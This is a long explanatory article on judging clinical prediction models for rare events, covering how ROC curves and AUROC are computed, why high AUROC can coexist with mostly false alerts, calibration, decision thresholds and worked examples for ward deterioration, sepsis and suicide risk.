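# ROC curves and AUROC for rare clinical events, and what else must be shown before a model is deployed

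## Rare events, risk scores and the four kinds of result

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate the chance that the patient has a condition or will develop one. Hospitals use such models to estimate the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), cardiac arrest and death on the ward, and researchers have built many more to predict suicide. Using survey data from 2,203 US hospitals, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 70% used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks.

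Researchers usually judge these models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, which *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* describes as the most commonly reported metric in clinical prediction research. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. It is hard to judge from the AUROC alone whether a hospital should use a model, especially when only one patient in a hundred has the event.

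### From patient data to an alert

eCARTv5, a model in real use, warns of deterioration on hospital wards. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, built it on 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory values, the time of day and nurses' notes on how much oxygen the patient is getting. Each time a new observation enters the patient's record, the software estimates the probability that the patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours, then rescales it to a score from 0 to 100. Churpek and colleagues examined two cut-offs, 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk.

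A score out of 100 is easy to mistake for a percentage. Epic, the market-leading US vendor of electronic health records, supplies a sepsis model that gives each adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. The same score can also mean different things at different sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned its own copy. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a cut-off of 14 and another needed 37.

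That cut-off is the decision threshold, the score or predicted risk at or above which the model triggers an alert or action, such as a page to a nurse, a visit from a rapid response team, or a different operation. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A commonly recommended threshold is 10%, at or above which the surgeon plans the more extensive operation. Hospitals can also choose a threshold based on the workload they can handle. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* evaluates thresholds that keep a ward between 3 and 10 alarms per 100 patient-days. For the same model, a lower threshold detects more events but also triggers more false alerts.

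### How rare the events are

The event rate, also called prevalence, is the share of patients who have the event. For cardiac arrest in hospital, the review *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest* gives rates of 900 to 1,000 per 100,000 hospitalised patients in the United States, 840 in China and 160 in the United Kingdom. Some of this variation presumably comes from differences in how countries count cases. The rate is higher in intensive care, where cardiac arrest occurs in 2–3% of admissions, according to *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*.

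Sepsis is more common, and its measured rate varies widely by health system and by definition. Wong and colleagues found baseline rates from 2.2% to 7.1% across their four health systems. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and got rates of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%.

Developers of deterioration models often raise the event rate by combining several outcomes. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, 4.6% of 111,346 hospitalisations included a deterioration event, but only 603 of the 5,114 events were cardiac arrests. Most of the rest were calls to a rapid response team or transfers to intensive care.

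Suicide is among the rarest events that clinical models try to predict. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses one-year suicide rates of 0.01% for the general population, 0.5% for people who have left a psychiatric hospital and 2.0% for people discharged after treatment for self-harm. The highest rate is 200 times the lowest.

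### One model, 100,000 admissions

Suppose a hospital group uses a model to predict deterioration in 100,000 admissions, and 1,000 of those patients (1%) deteriorate. At the threshold the group has chosen, the model flags 800 of the patients who deteriorate and 9,900 of those who don't. Each result is one of four kinds, depending on whether the model flagged the patient and whether the patient deteriorated.

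| | Event | Non-event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 (true positives) | 9,900 (false positives) | 10,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives) | 89,100 (true negatives) | 89,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

All the basic rates come from dividing one cell or total by another:

- Event rate: 1,000 / 100,000 = 1%.
- Sensitivity, the share of events that the model flags (also called recall or the true positive rate): 800 / 1,000 = 80%.
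- Specificity, the share of non-events that the model leaves unflagged: 89,100 / 99,000 = 90%. The remaining 10% is the false positive rate.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the event (also called precision): 800 / 10,700 = 7.5%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who do not have the event: 89,100 / 89,300 = 99.8%.

Sensitivity and specificity use the columns of the table, and PPV and NPV use the rows. As Van Calster and colleagues note, sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, which nobody knows when the alert goes off. A nurse who receives the alert knows only that the model has flagged this patient, so the PPV is the relevant figure. Here the PPV is 7.5%, so staff must check about 13 flagged patients to find one who will deteriorate (1 divided by 0.075). This is called the number needed to evaluate.

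A PPV of 7.5% is realistic. Dutta and colleagues report a PPV of 6.8% for the Epic model under the sepsis definition that gave an event rate of 1.2%.

An NPV of 99.8% makes the model's gain look a good deal larger than it is, because 99.0% of all patients would not have had the event anyway. The gain is still real, since the risk is about 1 in 450 among unflagged patients, compared with 1 in 100 among all patients.

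### Flagging nobody is 99% accurate

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. For the invented model, that is 800 plus 89,100 out of 100,000, or 89.9%. A model that flagged nobody would be right about all 99,000 non-events and wrong about all 1,000 events, giving an accuracy of 99%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out the general rule that, for an event rate *p* below one half, always predicting "no event" has an accuracy of 1 − *p*. This accuracy rises as the event becomes rarer, even though the policy never detects an event.

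A little algebra shows how hard the policy is to beat. Compared with flagging nobody, a working model gains one correct answer for each true positive and loses one for each false positive:

accuracy of the model − accuracy of flagging nobody = (true positives − false positives) / all patients

In the example, that is (800 − 9,900) / 100,000, or −9.1 percentage points. A model is therefore more accurate than flagging nobody only if more than half of its alerts are true, and few models of rare events come near that. The models in *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* had accuracies of 95% to 96% but flagged only 30% to 34% of the adolescents who had attempted suicide. The published figures imply an event rate of roughly 2.6%, so flagging nobody would have been about 97% accurate, better than all three models tested.

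Accuracy can even be lower for a model that ranks patients better. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, used a language model to predict from discharge summaries which patients with one of 11 types of cancer would die within 90 days. About 16% died. Predicting survival for everyone was right 83.6% of the time, averaged over the cancers. The language model had a mean AUROC of 0.858 but was right only 75.1% of the time, because it predicted death for 36% of patients.

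Zhan and colleagues then added five similar patients, with their outcomes, to the prompt. Accuracy rose to 82.8%, but the mean AUROC fell to 0.818. The model had become worse at ranking patients by risk, and accuracy rose only because it now predicted death for just 18% of them. Fitting a new threshold to the original scores, without the examples, gave a higher accuracy of 86.5%. With that threshold, the model predicted death for 9% of patients, little more than half the share who died.

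*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that accuracy is the right thing to maximise only when false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Maximising accuracy on a ward would therefore treat an unnecessary visit from a nurse as being as bad as a missed cardiac arrest.

### Four questions about a model

If accuracy is unsuitable, the measure to use instead depends on which of four separate questions the hospital wants to answer.

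| Question | Usual name | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rank patients correctly, with events above non-events? | Discrimination | AUROC |
| Are its predicted risks correct? | Calibration | Predicted risks plotted against the rates at which events occur |
| Do decisions at the chosen threshold do more good than harm? | Clinical utility | Net benefit, which subtracts weighted false positives from true positives |
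| Do patients fare better when staff use the model? | Clinical impact | A trial or other comparison of care with and without the model |

A good result of one kind doesn't guarantee a good result of another. If a model's predicted risks are all correct and every one is then halved, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but every predicted risk is now too low.

The questions also need different evidence. A researcher can study ranking and calibration with only a file of predictions and outcomes. Assessing clinical utility also requires a judgement about how many false alerts one true alert is worth. It also requires a fair comparator, which *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) takes to be the better of the two policies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one.

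Clinical impact cannot be measured from any such file. Dutta and colleagues ran the Epic model silently, storing its scores where clinicians could not see them. This is a sensible way to measure ranking, calibration and net benefit before switching a model on, but it cannot show whether the alerts would have helped anyone. Someone has to act on the scores to test that, as in the controlled trial of a cardiac arrest model that Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*.

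Most studies test only how well a model ranks patients. The systematic review *Identification of undiagnosed valvular heart disease in the community* covers 33 models for detecting heart valve disease from routine health records. Every study reported an AUROC or its equivalent, but researchers had assessed calibration for only 11 models and clinical utility for one. The reviewers found no study of clinical impact. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of hospital models for sepsis after major abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in only 9 of 45 studies.

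### What a high AUROC is supposed to prove

With so much of the evidence about ranking, it is tempting to let ranking settle the matter: the AUROC is high, so the model is safe to deploy. Few people would put it so baldly, but AUROC results do carry weight in practice. The headline finding of Churpek and colleagues was an AUROC of 0.83 for eCARTv5, and their study became the foundation for the model's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration. (They also measured PPV and calibration.)

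Other researchers have rejected this conclusion after seeing similar numbers. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of models for suicide and self-harm, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.93, and judged the models too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Van Calster and colleagues argue that even good discrimination and good calibration together do not justify the claim that "our model can be used to aid decisions about ovarian surgery".

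The gap in the argument is easy to locate. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To get from there to a safe deployment, the argument needs at least six further premises, which usually go unstated:

1. The estimate is precise. The study included enough events that a fresh sample of similar patients would give much the same AUROC.
2. The comparison matches the intended use. The model had to separate the kinds of patients that staff will need it to separate, at a time when a warning would still be news, and for the outcome they care about.
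3. Enough alerts are true. With 800 true alerts among 10,700, the staff of the invented hospital group would have to keep answering a pager that is wrong more than nine times out of ten.
4. The risks are correct. Among patients to whom the model assigns an 8% risk, about 8% go on to have the event.
5. The threshold fits the harms. The invented group accepts about 12 false alerts for each true one, and that has to be a reasonable price for the action that follows.
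6. Acting on an alert helps. Some treatment or closer watch changes what happens to the patient, and staff would not have started it just as soon without the model.

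## How an ROC curve is drawn and what its area measures

An ROC curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every decision threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. Both depend only on how the model ranks patients, so a short ranked list is enough to draw a curve by hand.

### Ten patients

Suppose a model scores ten patients, three of whom go on to have the event. With E for an event and N for a non-event, the order from highest score to lowest is:

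E N E N N E N N N N

The curve begins at the bottom left of the plot, with the threshold above every score. The model flags nobody at that threshold, so sensitivity and the false positive rate are both zero. The threshold then drops just far enough to flag one more patient at a time, until the model has flagged all ten. Three of the ten patients had the event, so flagging one of them raises the sensitivity by a third, and flagging one of the other seven raises the false positive rate by a seventh.

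| Patients flagged | Patient just added | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | E | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | N | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 3 | E | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| 4 | N | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| 5 | N | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| 6 | E | 1 | 3/7 |
| 7 to 10 | N each time | 1 | 4/7, rising to 1 |

Joined up, the points make a staircase that goes up for each event and right for each non-event. To find the area beneath it, treat each step to the right as a column one-seventh wide. The first column is 1/3 high, the next two are 2/3 high and the last four are 1 high:

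area = (1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 7 = 17/21 = 0.81

You can also get 17/21 without drawing the curve, by pairing every event with every non-event and counting the pairs in which the event has the higher score. There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The top-ranked event outscores all seven non-events, the next outscores six, and the last outscores four, for a total of 17.

The two methods have to agree. The height of a column is the sensitivity when the threshold reaches one particular non-event, which is the share of events that scored above that patient. Adding up the columns therefore counts every correctly ordered pair. For *m* events and *n* non-events, the general formula is:

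AUROC = (pairs with the event higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (*m* × *n*)

The top line is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in another.

Ties count as half because lowering the threshold past a shared score flags both patients at once. The curve then moves diagonally, leaving half of that pair's area under it. If the second and third patients in the list had the same score, the count would be 17.5 out of 21, or 0.83.

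Ties are common when the score is coarse. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, used one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal cases made 2,958 pairs, of which 310 were ties. Counting each tie as half gave 0.893, exactly the area under the curve when its points are joined by straight lines. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911, which is larger because straight lines between so few points run below the smooth curve.

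The method comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise. Hanley and McNeil credit Green and Swets with showing that the area is the chance that an observer shown two stimuli, only one of which contains the signal, picks the right one. They credit Bamber with linking the area to the Mann–Whitney test, and they explained both results to radiologists in their own paper. About thirty years later, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) estimated in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate…* that more than 6,000 papers a year were using the area to judge classification rules.

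### The corners, the diagonal and the slope

Every ROC curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the model flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. Flagging nobody was the policy that was 99% accurate in the invented hospital group. A perfect model's curve would go straight up to the top left corner, where every event is flagged with no false positives, and then straight across.

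Random scores produce the diagonal between the two ends. If a hospital flags 30% of its patients by lottery, it will flag about 30% of those who have the event and about 30% of those who don't. The area under the diagonal is 0.5. An area below 0.5 means the model tends to rank patients backwards, and reversing its scores turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

With thousands of patients, the staircase looks like a smooth curve. Lowering the threshold slightly flags a few more events and a few more non-events, and the slope at that point is the share of all events gained divided by the share of all non-events gained. This is the likelihood ratio of that score, or how many times more common the score is among events than among non-events. A useful model's curve starts steep, because the highest scores are much more common among events, and flattens as the threshold falls.

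### The invented model as two bell curves

The invented deterioration model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which gives one point on its ROC curve, at a false positive rate of 10%. Drawing the rest of the curve requires an assumption about how the model's scores are distributed.

Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation, and the average event scores 2.12 standard deviations above the average non-event. A threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the non-event average has 90% of non-events below it. This threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below the event average, so 80% of events score above it. The curve therefore passes through the point where the false positive rate is 10% and the true positive rate is 80%.

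For the area, draw one event and one non-event at random and subtract the second score from the first. The difference also follows a normal distribution. Its average is 2.12 and its standard deviation is √2, because the two variances, each equal to 1, add up. The event has the higher score whenever the difference is above zero, so:

AUROC = Φ(2.12 / √2) = Φ(1.50) = 0.93

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. In *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1*, Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues (2020) simulated a marker whose averages were 0.8 standard deviations apart and gave its true AUROC as 0.71. The formula gives the same value, Φ(0.8 / √2).

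Other points on the curve come from moving the threshold:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Slope (likelihood ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 15 |
| 5% | 68% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.1 |

At the hospital group's chosen threshold, the curve's slope is 1.6. There is one event for every 99 non-events, so a patient whose score is exactly at the threshold has odds of 1.6 to 99, a risk of about 1.6%. Flagged patients as a whole have a higher risk, 7.5%, because many score well above the threshold.

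Hanley and McNeil stress that the area equals the chance of ranking a random pair correctly whatever the shape of the two distributions, so the bell curves are only a convenience.

### What the area leaves out

An ROC curve doesn't show which threshold produced each point unless someone marks the thresholds. Verbakel and colleagues looked at 86 studies that tested existing prediction models on new patients. Of these, 52 showed ROC curves with no thresholds marked, and just one marked several. Neither an unmarked curve nor its AUROC shows how a model performs at the threshold clinicians would use. For example, the same paper tests a model that predicts whether men treated for testicular cancer still have tumour in their lymph nodes, which surgeons would then remove. Its AUROC was 0.77. At a risk threshold of 20%, which earlier work had suggested was clinically reasonable, the model had a sensitivity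 of 99% and a specificity of 7%. Using the model at that threshold would have sent nearly everyone for surgery, including 93% of the men who didn't need it.

The area also doesn't depend on the size of the predicted risks, so halving every risk leaves it unchanged. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe the AUROC as measuring how an ideally calibrated version of the model would perform, even if its actual outputs are poorly calibrated.

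The AUROC also doesn't depend on the event rate, because sensitivity is calculated only among events and the false positive rate only among non-events. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated models on data with event rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. The typical AUROC was the same at all three rates as long as the distribution of scores within each group stayed the same. This makes it possible to compare how well patients are ranked at hospitals with different event rates. It also means that almost any share of a model's alerts could be false even if its AUROC is 0.93.

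Finally, the area does not reflect the consequences of each kind of error. The AUROC is the average sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, each counted equally. For the invented model, more than half of the 0.93 comes from false positive rates above 50%. At those rates, the hospital group would flag more than 49,500 patients who were not going to deteriorate. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as "useful".

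### Two models with the same area

Suppose that the hospital group is offered a second model, also with an AUROC of 0.93. Its scores for non-events follow the same bell curve as before. Its scores for events are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, and their average is 2.71. (The formula becomes Φ(2.71 / √(1 + 1.5²)), which is again Φ(1.50).)

| False positive rate | False alerts | Events found by first model | Events found by second model |
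|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 420 | 600 |
| 10% | 9,900 | 800 | 830 |
| 20% | 19,800 | 900 | 890 |
| 50% | 49,500 | 980 | 960 |

The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 17%, so the better model depends on the false positive rate a hospital can accept, which the AUROC doesn't take into account. A ward that can tolerate only 990 false alerts should prefer the second model, which finds 180 more of the 1,000 patients who deteriorate. If missing an event is so bad that the hospital will accept a false positive rate of 50%, the first model is slightly better.

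Richardson and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation with two models that differed sharply among their highest scores. The area to the left of a 10% false positive rate, a form of partial AUROC, distinguished the models, but the full area did not.

ROC curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects crossing whenever developers compare models of similar quality, and cites a test of several classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier whose curve lay above all the others. When curves differ in shape, the model with the larger area can be the worse choice. Van Calster (2020) describes two models, where the one with the lower AUROC had the higher net benefit at a risk threshold of 20%.

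Some crossings are due to chance. Verbakel and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 500 patients, about 110 of them with the event, and plotted the same model's curve each time. Even curves with the same area varied considerably in shape. A crossing in one small study is therefore weak evidence that two models differ.

### What an AUROC of 0.93 does not mean

The AUROC is different from the percentage of patients a model classifies correctly, which depends on the threshold. The invented model has an AUROC of 0.93 whatever the threshold, but it classifies 89.9% of patients correctly at its current threshold and would reach 99% if the hospital raised the threshold until the model flagged nobody. The tutorial *Use of ROC curves in clinical and experimental studies* wrongly states that "an AUC of 0.7 indicates a 70% likelihood of correctly classifying the case".

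If a nurse were given two patients, exactly one of whom will deteriorate, and picked the one with the higher score, she would be right 93% of the time. On a real ward, patients don't come in such pairs, and she has to decide about each one separately.

The model does not detect 93% of events, and a flagged patient's chance of deteriorating is 7.5%, not 93%. To detect 93% of events, it would need a threshold that also flagged about 26% of non-events, or some 25,600 patients.

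White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, found several such errors while reading abstracts for another purpose. One abstract treated the AUROC as a direct measure of sensitivity or specificity, and another as a regression coefficient. A third reported a "highest" AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

### Is 0.8 good?

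Many papers label AUROC values with words such as "fair" or "good", but the labels differ between papers. *Use of ROC curves in clinical and experimental studies* calls an AUROC of 0.75 "poor". *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques*, a 2025 review, uses a scale from earlier work on which 0.75 is "acceptable", and it is "fair" on two of the scales that White and colleagues collected. The labels for an AUROC of 0.65 range from "worthless" to "acceptable". The ward model eCARTv5, with an AUROC of 0.83, could be "good" or "excellent", or "outstanding" on the scale in *Identifying the Oxidative Stress-related Hub Genes in Dilated Cardiomyopathy by Bioinformatics Analysis*, a July 2026 paper on heart muscle disease.

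White and colleagues found no clear origin or scientific basis for these cut-offs, and suspected that the labels also did harm by giving researchers a target. They searched more than 19 million entries in PubMed, the main database of medical abstracts, and extracted 306,888 AUROC values and confidence limits. A histogram of the AUROCs showed too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. If nobody were aiming at a target, the histogram should be smooth, since nothing about patients makes 0.80 special.

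This pattern could arise without anyone tweaking an analysis if journals preferred papers with an AUROC above the next cut-off. The researchers therefore looked at *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results and does not select papers for novelty. They found a similar pattern there, with a clear excess just above 0.8, so journal preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Other possible explanations are that researchers re-analyse their data until the number improves, or try many models and report the best. A histogram can't show which papers' results were produced this way, but readers have slightly more reason to ask how many models were tried when the reported AUROC is 0.81 than when it is 0.84.

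### Hand's objection

The statistician David Hand has a more basic complaint about using the AUROC to compare models. Suppose a hospital doesn't know how much worse a missed event is than a false alert. It could list the plausible ratios, give each one a weight, find the model's best threshold for each, and take the weighted average of the harm done by the remaining errors. Hand proved that, for a particular set of weights, this average harm is proportional to 1 − AUROC, so it falls as the area rises. But those weights come from the model's own scores, so different models get different weights.

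Each threshold is the best one for a particular ratio of the harm of a missed event to the harm of a false alert. Acting at a risk of 10% or more, for instance, is best when a missed event is nine times as bad as a false alert. The AUROC in effect weights each ratio by the number of patients whose risk equals the best threshold for that ratio. In the invented example, half of the patients have a risk below about 0.11%, so half of the weight goes to ratios above roughly 900 to 1. For a weaker model of the same admissions, with its two bell curves only 0.8 standard deviations apart, the halfway point is about 135 to 1. The weighting therefore changes with the model, even though missing a deteriorating patient is equally harmful whichever model the hospital buys. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person's height.

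Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, made two replies. They pointed out that the chance of ranking a random pair correctly means the same thing for every model, so the objection applies only to people who treat the area as a measure of how good the resulting decisions are. They also argued that even this second use can be made consistent. Hand's result assumes that users always choose the best threshold for their costs, which Flach and colleagues considered overly optimistic. Suppose instead that users pick a patient at random and set the threshold at that patient's score, whatever the costs. If every balance of costs is equally likely, the average loss again falls in a straight line as the AUROC rises, and the weights no longer depend on the model. With events and non-events given equal importance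 overall:

average loss = 1/4 + (1 − AUROC) / 2

Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4 here, because randomly chosen thresholds are often bad ones.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos accepted that the AUROC is consistent when thresholds come from the share of patients flagged, as they might in a screening programme with limited staff. They objected that it then treats every share as equally likely, from almost nobody to almost everybody. This is a serious problem for a hospital, because one that flags 10.7% of admissions, as in the invented group, would never consider flagging 60% or 90%. The reply by Flach and colleagues makes the AUROC consistent as a measure of decisions, but only by averaging over a range of thresholds, including some that no ward would use.

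Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same cost weights for every model, but someone still has to choose them. His original default gave most weight to fairly equal costs for false positives and false negatives, which is a poor fit for cardiac arrest. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposed an asymmetric default for problems in which one group is much larger than the other.

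In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) give a limited role to measures that average over thresholds, which they consider particularly useful when someone has to choose a model before the threshold is known. Once a hospital has chosen a threshold, the model with the highest AUROC may not perform best at it.

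## Why a high AUROC can come with mostly false alerts

The hypothetical deterioration model has an AUROC of 0.93, yet 9,900 of its 10,700 alerts are false. It wrongly flags only 10% of the patients who don't deteriorate, but they outnumber the patients who do by 99 to 1.

### PPV depends on the event rate

Take *N* patients with an event rate of *p*. There are *Np* events, and the model flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. There are *N*(1 − *p*) non-events, and it flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. PPV is true alerts divided by all alerts, so *N* cancels out:

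PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

For the invented model this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or 7.5%. Now keep its sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 90%, and change only the event rate among the 100,000 admissions:

| Event rate | True alerts | False alerts | PPV | Number needed to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% | 2.1 |
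| 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% | 126 |

The AUROC is 0.93 in every row. Staff handle almost as many alerts in the last row as in the one before it (10,070 compared with 10,700), but they find only a tenth as many deteriorating patients.

Sensitivity and specificity can change between groups of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, in about a third of which these measures varied with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. If the change were 0.5 points, moving the invented model from a 10% event rate to a 1% event rate would raise its specificity from 90% to 94.5%. Its PPV would then be 13% instead of 7.5%, still far below the 47% at the 10% event rate.

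### The same formula in odds

The odds of an event are the number of events divided by the number of non-events, so an event rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Dividing true alerts by false alerts gives a simpler version of the formula:

odds after an alert = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last factor is the positive likelihood ratio, which covers every score at or above the threshold, whereas the slope of the ROC curve is the likelihood ratio for one exact score. For the invented model it is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so an alert raises the odds of the event from 1:99 to 8:99. That is 8 true alerts in every 107, or 7.5% again. When the event is very rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so you can multiply the event rate by the likelihood ratio to estimate the PPV. With an event rate of 0.1%, the PPV is about 0.8%.

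When a condition is rare enough, most positive results from even an excellent test are false. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV screening test was repeatedly positive, while a second type of test was inconclusive. The screening test had a positive likelihood ratio of about 200. But only about 1 in 5,000 female college students her age had HIV at the time, so her chance of having it, given the positive screening test, was about 4%.

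### How specific the model would have to be

Suppose the invented hospital group wants half its alerts to be true. The odds of an event are 1 to 99 before an alert and must be 1 to 1 after it, so the likelihood ratio must be 99. With sensitivity still at 80%, the false positive rate can be at most 0.8 / 99, or 0.81%, so specificity must be at least 99.2%. Raising sensitivity to 100% would lower the required specificity only to 99.0%.

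A small drop in specificity can therefore greatly reduce the PPV. Romero-Brufau and colleagues calculate that at an event rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 99%, lowering the specificity from 99% to 96% halves the PPV, from about 67% to 34%.

The group could get a PPV of 50% from its existing model by raising the threshold. If the scores follow the two bell curves used earlier, a false positive rate of 1% gives 420 true alerts and 990 false ones, a PPV of 30%. A PPV of 50% requires a false positive rate of about 0.25%, and at that rate the model finds only about 245 of the 1,000 patients who deteriorate.

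Real scores involve the same trade-off between sensitivity and PPV. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* reports that the National Early Warning Score had a sensitivity of 72% at a threshold with a PPV of 5%, and 42% at a threshold with a PPV of 10%. A precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity across all thresholds, and the area under it is the AUPRC.

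### Sepsis in children

In *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, Alpern, Scott and colleagues (2025) built models to predict which children in an emergency department would develop sepsis within 48 hours of arriving. The models used data from the first four hours of care, and the researchers excluded children who already had sepsis by then. They trained the models on 1,604,422 visits and tested them on 719,298 later ones. The better type of model, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.94 and positive likelihood ratios for sepsis of 4.67 to 6.18.

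The paper's abstract gives those figures but not the event rate or the PPV, so readers can't work out from it how many alerts would be true. PECARN, the paediatric emergency research network whose hospitals supplied the data, gives the missing numbers in its summary. Children developed sepsis after 0.37% of the test visits. At a threshold that detected 90% of these cases, the specificity was 80.7% and the number needed to evaluate was 59, which is a PPV of 1.7%.

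The odds formula gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.193, or 4.7, and 0.37% times 4.7 is about 1.7%. Over the whole test set, the model flags about one visit in five, producing about 2,400 true alerts and 138,000 false ones. At the highest reported likelihood ratio, 6.18, the PPV would be 2.2%. Powers Health's *AI Might Help Predict Sepsis Risk Among Sick Kids* (2025) quotes the researchers acknowledging that "limited positive predictive values underscore the difficulty" of predicting so rare an outcome.

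*Using machine learning to predict sepsis in kids*, an appraisal for paediatricians from Don't Forget the Bubbles, calls the figure of 59 the "number needed to treat", which means the number of patients who must receive a treatment for one to benefit. The number needed to treat would be 59 only if acting on the alert helped every flagged child who had sepsis.

### Suicide and self-harm

Spittal and colleagues calculated PPVs for suicide and self-harm at various event rates and likelihood ratios. The pooled likelihood ratios in their review ran from 6.5 to 9.9, so the columns for 6 and 10 roughly cover what existing models achieve. The invented model's likelihood ratio of 8 is also in this range.

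| Outcome within one year | Event rate | PPV at a ratio of 6 | PPV at 10 | PPV at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 11% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 29% | 41% | 78% |
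| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 53% | 66% | 91% |

Spittal and colleagues point out that predictions for the patients in the lower rows, where results look more promising, are most useful over days or weeks, when fewer events occur. The rate of self-harm is 2.1% in the four weeks after leaving a psychiatric hospital, compared with 6.5% over the year. Even a model with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a PPV of only 30% over those four weeks, compared with 58% over the year.

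The AUROC is a poor guide to which column a model belongs in. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the pooled AUROC was 0.69 for suicide and 0.80 for self-harm, yet the likelihood ratios were 9.9 and 9.4. (The first is very uncertain, with an interval from 3.8 to 21.9.)

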